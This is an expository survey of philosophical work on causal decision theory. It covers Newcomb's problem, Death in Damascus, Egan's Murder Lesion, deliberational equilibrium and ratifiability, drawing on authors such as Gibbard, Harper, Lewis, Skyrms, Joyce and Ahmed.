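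In Gallow's *Riches and Rationality* (2019), a one-boxer called Erica answers that someone looking at a full box has different evidence from someone looking at an empty one, and so faces a different choice. She thinks a fair comparison is between people with the same options, beliefs and desires. Chloe, a two-boxer, thinks it is between people with the same money in front of them, and on that comparison two-boxers always do better. Chloe eventually concludes that the sign of rationality is how much wealth a person creates in the long run, not how much she ends up with.

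Wells, in *Equal Opportunity and Newcomb's Problem*, supports Chloe's side with a game in which an observer puts in the million for people with blue eyes. In this game, blue-eyed people tend to take one box and others tend to take both. The one-boxers get rich, but only because of their eyes, and they give up $1,000 each time by not taking both boxes. Wells thinks Newcomb's problem is no different if the predictor works from a brain scan, with a feature of the brain in place of blue eyes. A one-boxer can reply that an agent who knows her own eye color learns nothing about the box from her choice. Wells grants this, and accepts that evidential decision theory therefore favors taking both boxes in the eye-color game. The comparison still shows that a group can be richer without choosing better, so the one-boxers' wealth alone doesn't settle which choice is right.

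Ahmed (2019), in *Frankfurt cases and the Newcomb Problem*, argues that a two-boxer may have had the opportunity to get the million after all. In his example, Jones can press a button marked O, which pays $1,000, or one marked M, which by itself pays nothing. A chip in his brain looks for a pattern that always precedes a choice of M and only sometimes precedes a choice of O. If the chip detects it, a man called Black alters the machine so that either button pays an extra million. Jones never shows the pattern, presses O and gets $1,000. Ahmed concludes that Jones had an opportunity to get the million, because nobody was stopping him from pressing M and Black had made sure that he couldn't press M without getting it.

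This depends on the view, from the debate about free will, that Black can remove an option just by standing ready to intervene. Ahmed claims only that people who hold that view can't also excuse two-boxers for lack of opportunity. Someone who rejects the view can reopen the dispute about counterfactuals by saying that Jones would have got nothing by pressing M, given that the pattern was absent and the machine unaltered.

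A better test would give everyone the same opportunities. Wells proposes one in which a fair coin decides whether a box holds a $6,000 check or a $4,000 bill. An agent can take the box free or pay $3,000 for it. A predictor sets a light by a rule that combines the box's contents with its prediction of her choice, and she must pay $2,000 to choose without looking at the light. If she looks, paying for the box will be better news than taking it free, whichever way the light is set. A follower of V foresees this, pays the $2,000 to avoid looking, and takes the box free, for an average loss of $1,000. A follower of U looks, takes the box free anyway, and gains $1,000 on average. *Equal Opportunities in Newcomb's Problem and Elsewhere* disputes the example, arguing that it can be turned into four different decision problems and that followers of V do at least as well in all of them. The paper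 also describes a case in which followers of U have equal opportunities and end up worse off.

Some two-boxers accept that such cases exist. Spencer and Wells, in *Why Take Both Boxes?*, say that one-boxers usually choose in "lucrative" rooms and two-boxers in "impoverished" ones, but they also describe a game where every room contains the same amount. The agent presses a white or a black button, with either hand, and gets what is in the matching box. One box holds $100 and the other is empty, and a predictor has tried to put the $100 in the box she won't choose. She earns an extra $5 for using her right hand, but the predictor is 90 per cent accurate about right-handed presses and only 50 per cent about left-handed ones. Right-handers average $15 and left-handers $50. Yet for each button, pressing it with the right hand causally dominates pressing it with the left.

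Spencer and Wells think the agent in the button game should use her left hand, so they give up causal dominance as a general principle. They defend two-boxing with a narrower principle, on which an agent should do an act if she can know that it will turn out better than any alternative would, and would still know this after deciding on it. In Newcomb's problem, she can know this about taking both boxes. In the button game, no act meets this condition, because as soon as she decides to press a button with her right hand, she has reason to think the money is in the other box.

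## How did the theory develop, and where does it run into trouble?

Gallow notes that the earliest versions of the theory used counterfactuals and hardly mentioned causation, and that later authors, not Gibbard and Harper, introduced the name "causal decision theory". In his *Reply to Commentators* (2022), Gibbard says that he would rather call U "instrumental" expected utility, since an act can matter for more than what it causes. For example, someone who nods in a conversation indicates agreement. Her nod doesn't cause her to do so, but when she is deciding whether to nod, it matters that she would be indicating agreement if she did. Gibbard also says that he and Harper regretted burying their credit to Stalnaker in a footnote.

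### From outcomes to chances

Lewis accepted the idea but rejected conditional excluded middle, which Gibbard and Harper had used to make the probabilities in U add up to 1. Suppose you have a fair coin in your pocket and never toss it. By conditional excluded middle, either it would have landed heads if you had tossed it, or it would not have. Fusco explains that this is awkward because one of the two can be true only if the nearest world where you toss the coin is a heads-world or a tails-world, and nothing about a fair coin seems to make either one nearer. Lewis thought the objection decisive. On his own account of counterfactuals, S has to hold in all the nearest worlds where A holds, so if heads-worlds and tails-worlds tie, "it would have landed heads" and "it would have landed tails" are both false. U then goes wrong in the same way as it did with the $100 bet on a coin.

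Lewis still thought there was a fact about the chances. If you had tossed the coin, its chance of landing heads would have been 0.5. So he replaced Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals with what he called dependency hypotheses. A dependency hypothesis K is a full account of how the things the agent cares about do and don't depend causally on what she does now. His formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × V(A and K)

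where V(A and K) is the average desirability of the ways in which A and K might both be true. In the case of the $100 bet, there is only one hypothesis to consider, on which taking the bet brings equal chances of losing $99 and losing $100. Taking it has a U-utility of −99.5, and refusing it has 0. In Newcomb's problem there are two hypotheses: the million is there whichever act she chooses, or it is missing whichever she chooses. She gives them the same weights for both acts, so two-boxing is still $1,000 ahead.

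Skyrms reached a similar formula by sorting the facts into those the agent may influence and those she can't. Let K now be a full description of the factors outside her influence, and C a description of the ones she may influence. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets it out, Skyrms's formula is

U(A) = Σ P(K) × [Σ P(C | A and K) × D(A and C and K)]

For Stalnaker's smoker, the Ks would include whether he has a genetic disposition to cancer, and the Cs whether he gets cancer. Inside the brackets he uses conditional probabilities, as Jeffrey would. But he weights the Ks by his present probabilities for them, so whatever smoking would indicate about his genes doesn't count against it.

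These formulas agree with Gibbard and Harper's when there is a fact about which outcome each act would lead to. A dependency hypothesis then needs to include only one counterfactual for each act, which gives that act's outcome. Adding up the probabilities of the hypotheses on which A would lead to O gives P(A □→ O), so Lewis's sum becomes Gibbard and Harper's. Gallow shows that Lewis's and Skyrms's formulas also agree with each other in chancy cases, provided that each K together with an act fixes the chances and the agent has no foreknowledge beyond those chances.

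Skyrms had hoped to avoid counterfactuals because they are ambiguous in English, though he accepted that his theory could be restated with them. Gibbard doubts that anyone can avoid them just by choosing a suitable set of Ks. He recalls an example in which King David wants Bathsheba but fears that taking her would provoke a revolt. If David divides the possibilities into "revolt" and "no revolt", taking her is better in both, and he repeats the mistake of the student who didn't study. Ruling out that division requires saying what makes a set of Ks suitable, and Gibbard thinks we need counterfactuals, or something else that serves the same purpose, to do that.

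Even the chances may not always be definite. James Joyce, whose 1999 book defends causal decision theory, asked what the chance is that a child you never had would have become a dentist, and thought there was no answer. He and Howard Sobel therefore used a more general method, which spreads the probability of each world where the agent doesn't do A over nearby worlds where she does.

### Is it really about causation?

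Brian Hedden argued in 2023 that counterfactual decision theory is different from causal decision theory, and better. Gallow, who disagrees, describes one of Hedden's examples. You want a window to break and don't care how. Someone else has just thrown a rock that will break it. If you throw one too, your rock will knock the other aside and break the window instead. Your throw would cause the window to break, so someone who judged acts by how likely they are to cause good results would see a reason to throw. But throwing has a lower U than not throwing, because the window will break either way and throwing takes some effort.

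Gallow answers that every version of causal decision theory gives this verdict. He distinguishes causing an event from influencing whether it happens. Your throw would cause the window to break, but you have no influence over whether it breaks, and Lewis and Skyrms built influence into their formulas. Gallow grants that they sometimes wrote carelessly, as when Lewis mentioned acts that "tend to cause good results".

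Another of Hedden's examples is a walk that you would enjoy for its own sake. The walk can't cause itself, so he thinks a properly causal theory would ignore its value. Gallow replies that an outcome includes the act as well as what follows from it, so the walk's value counts in full. Gibbard's point about nodding is similar, and both examples suggest that "causal" was an unfortunate choice of word. But the formula Hedden prefers is U itself, so this disagreement is mostly about the name. Hedden does disagree with Lewis about chancy cases. He thinks that if there is no fact about what an act would lead to, there may be no fact about the chances either.

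Sjölander (2026), in *A causal modeling perspective on decision theory*, draws a different distinction using structural equations, which give each variable as a function of its direct causes and some random variation. To work out what would happen if a woman smoked, we delete the equation that determines whether she smokes, set smoking to "yes", and leave the other equations as they are. Sjölander defines causal decision theory as choosing the act that would have the best average result across a population, and proposes a "personal decision theory" in which each agent considers only her own expected result. Suppose smoking would benefit 60 per cent of people and harm the rest, and everyone knows which group she is in. If the benefits and harms are equally large, everyone smokes under the first theory, but only those who would benefit smoke under the second. Gibbard and Harper's counterfactuals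 begin "if I were to do A", so their U is closer to Sjölander's personal theory than to the one Sjölander calls causal.

Sjölander also compares theories by how much money people would get if a policymaker could make all of them follow the same one. In Newcomb's problem, followers of U would do better than followers of V only if switching people from V to U raised the probability of a two-boxing prediction by less than 0.001, the smaller prize divided by the larger. A two-boxer can accept this as a reason to teach people V before the predictor examines them, but it doesn't help someone decide what to take once the contents of the boxes are fixed.

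### Death in Damascus

Gibbard and Harper themselves raised a harder problem for U, using a story Gibbard had heard from his mother as a child. A man meets Death in Damascus. Death looks surprised, then says he will come for the man tomorrow. The man flees to Aleppo overnight, and the next day Death knocks at his door there. Death explains that he was surprised to see the man in Damascus because he knew he was to find him in Aleppo.

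To make this a decision problem, they suppose that Death works from an appointment book filled in weeks ago using very reliable predictions. The man dies if he is in the city the book names and survives otherwise. He knows all this and has to choose between staying in Damascus and going to Aleppo.

Let the book be 99 per cent accurate, and let survival be worth 1 and death 0. Suppose the man is 90 per cent sure that he will go to Aleppo. His probability that the book names Aleppo is then (0.9 × 0.99) + (0.1 × 0.01) = 0.892. If it does, he would survive by staying where he is, so

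U(stay) = 0.892

U(go) = 0.108

He should stay, according to U. But as he becomes more inclined to stay, he gains evidence that the book names Damascus. Once he is 90 per cent sure that he will stay, the U-values of staying and going are swapped, and he should go. In Newcomb's problem, two-boxing has the higher U whatever the agent expects to do, but here the man's expectations about his own choice reverse the ranking, so any decision he makes gives him a reason to change it. V ranks the two cities equally whatever he expects to do, because his chance of surviving is 0.01 given either choice.

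### Murder Lesion

In 2007 Andy Egan argued that in cases like this U can give the wrong answer. Harper discusses Egan's best-known example, Murder Lesion, in Joyce's version. An agent has a gun aimed at a despot. Life in his country will improve if he shoots and hits, but will get much worse if he shoots and misses. One person in five has a brain lesion that gives them the nerve to shoot but makes their hands tremble, so that they always miss. Eight in ten people with the lesion shoot. Only one in ten of the others do, and they always hit.

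| | Lesion | No lesion |
|---|---|---|
| Shoot | −30 | 10 |
| Don't shoot | 0 | 0 |

The agent's probability of having the lesion is 0.2, so U(shoot) = (0.2 × −30) + (0.8 × 10) = 2. U(don't shoot) = 0, so he should shoot according to U. But out of every 100 people, 24 shoot, and 16 of those 24 have the lesion. If he learns that he is going to shoot, his probability of having the lesion rises to 16/24, or two thirds, and U(shoot) drops to about −16.7.

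Deciding not to shoot is unstable too. Only 4 of the 76 people who hold back have the lesion, so a man who learns that he is one of the 76 will think that he would almost certainly have hit if he had shot. By his new probabilities, shooting has a U-utility of about 7.9.

Egan thought shooting was clearly irrational. In his view, causal decision theorists go wrong because they hold fixed their initial beliefs about what their acts would cause, when they should anticipate what they will learn by acting. This suggests repairing the theory to judge each act by the beliefs the agent would have after choosing it, which means replacing P(A □→ O) with P(A □→ O | A) in the formula for U.

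Fusco shows that this repair turns U back into V. Gibbard and Harper had proved that P(A □→ O | A) equals P(O | A), so the repaired formula is Jeffrey's. The −16.7 for shooting is its V-utility, and in Newcomb's problem the repaired formula gives taking one box the higher value. Egan agrees that one should take both boxes, so he can't adopt the formula, and Fusco notes that Egan claimed only that the original U was mistaken. Lewis's move from outcomes to chances doesn't help. Fusco proves that the same result holds for chances, because if the agent does A, the chances there would be if she did A are the actual ones.

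Gibbard and Harper had already noticed that once a person decides on an act, its U-utility equals its V-utility, but that this doesn't hold for the acts she rejects. For someone who has just decided to take one box, taking both still has a higher U-utility. In his reply, Gibbard draws from this the general principle that an agent who compares two acts must use the same probabilities for both. He thinks that evidential decision theory and Egan's repair violate this principle in the same way.

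But the principle doesn't settle whether to shoot. Holding back is better by 16.7 if the agent uses the probabilities he would have after deciding to shoot, while shooting is better by 7.9 if he uses the ones he would have after deciding to hold back. Gibbard is inclined to agree with Egan that anticipated beliefs sometimes matter.

An agent can use anticipated beliefs and still take both boxes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a proposal that Gallow (2020) and David Barnett (2022) made for choices between two acts. For each act, the agent supposes that she has chosen it and works out how much its U-utility would then exceed the other's. Shooting scores −16.7 and holding back −7.9, so the agent should hold back, as Egan wanted. Two-boxing scores 1,000 and one-boxing −1,000. Staying and going both score −0.98, which seems reasonable because the man has no good options. Jack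 Spencer objects that the proposal sometimes forbids an act the agent is going to do, even though the act has better prospects than the alternative, given that she does it.

### Deliberating until nothing changes

Joyce keeps U but has the agent think for longer. When the agent finds that shooting has a U-utility of 2, he becomes more likely to shoot, which is evidence that he has the lesion. If he acts on his first calculation, he ignores this readily available evidence. He should recalculate until doing so no longer changes his beliefs. This happens when the probability he assigns to having the lesion reaches 0.25, because U(shoot) is then (0.25 × −30) + (0.75 × 10) = 0, the same as for holding back. With the frequencies above, he is then about 32 per cent likely to shoot. Joyce concludes that either choice is permissible. In the Damascus case, the man's beliefs stop changing when he is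 equally likely to choose either city, and each then has a U-utility of 0.5.

In an appendix to Harper's chapter, Skyrms proves that an agent in such a case will reach this point if he shifts his leanings smoothly towards whichever act looks better. An agent who shifts them in steps can overshoot. When Sona Ghosh simulated Murder Lesion with an updating rule from game theory, the probability of shooting ended up jumping back and forth between 0.07 and 0.86. Skyrms's remedy is to take smaller steps after each cycle.

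Joyce's conclusion will still seem wrong to anyone who shares Egan's intuition. Joyce doesn't give the intuition much weight, because psychologists have found many errors about choice that persist when people reflect. Harper suspects that moral qualms about killing also affect it. An agent who shoots will immediately regret it, since he will then think he probably has the lesion. Frank Arntzenius thinks this regret counts against shooting, but Joyce disagrees. The agent knows that his decision can't affect whether he has the lesion, and when he chooses he has already taken all his evidence into account, so Joyce thinks he has no reason yet to trust the belief behind the regret.

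Harper long defended a stricter requirement, that a rational choice must be ratifiable. An act is ratifiable if it has the highest U-utility on the supposition that the agent chooses it. Neither staying nor going is ratifiable, but tossing a fair coin to choose the city is, as long as nobody could have predicted how it would land. If the man supposes that he will toss it, he has no reason to think that the book names one city rather than the other. Game theorists call such a plan a mixed strategy.

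Gibbard objected in 1992 that the coin toss only ties with its alternatives. A man who has decided to toss the coin gives a U-utility of 0.5 to tossing it, and also to staying or going without tossing it. So U gives him no reason to toss the coin rather than just stay or go.

In 2014, Arif Ahmed turned this tie into an objection to causal decision theory. Suppose the man has to pay a small fee to use the coin. When he is evenly divided, each city has a U-utility of 0.5 and the coin has slightly less, so by U he should refuse to pay. Ahmed called this "absurd advice", because people who just pick a city die 99 times out of 100, while people who pay for the coin survive half the time. The two-boxer's usual excuse, that the poor never had a chance to be rich, doesn't work here, because everyone who died could have survived by going to the other city.

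Joyce accepts the advice. One of the two cities would save the man, and he already thinks he has an even chance of picking it, so by paying for the coin he would be buying a chance he already has. Joyce adds that if the man could pay the day before to avoid the choice, paying would have the higher U. Harper finds this helpful but says that if the predictor were perfect, he would still be unwilling to pick either city.

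Joyce's arguments have led Harper to consider giving up ratifiability as a requirement, though with reservations. One of these reservations rests on another of Ghosh's calculations. Joyce had written the U-utility of each option in Murder Lesion as an average of the U-utilities it would have after each decision the agent might make. This gives three equations, for shooting, holding back and the mixed strategy. In Ghosh's solution, the agent is certain to choose the mixed strategy, although all three options have the same U-utility. This is weak support for ratifiability, because the equations have many other solutions. The mixed strategy is a weighted average of shooting and holding back, so its equation follows from the other two. Ghosh noticed that changing one number in its thirteenth decimal place produced a different answer.

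In his reply, Gibbard agrees with Harper on nearly everything. He says he is "baffled" by decision instability, and he is still puzzled by strategies that only tie with their alternatives.
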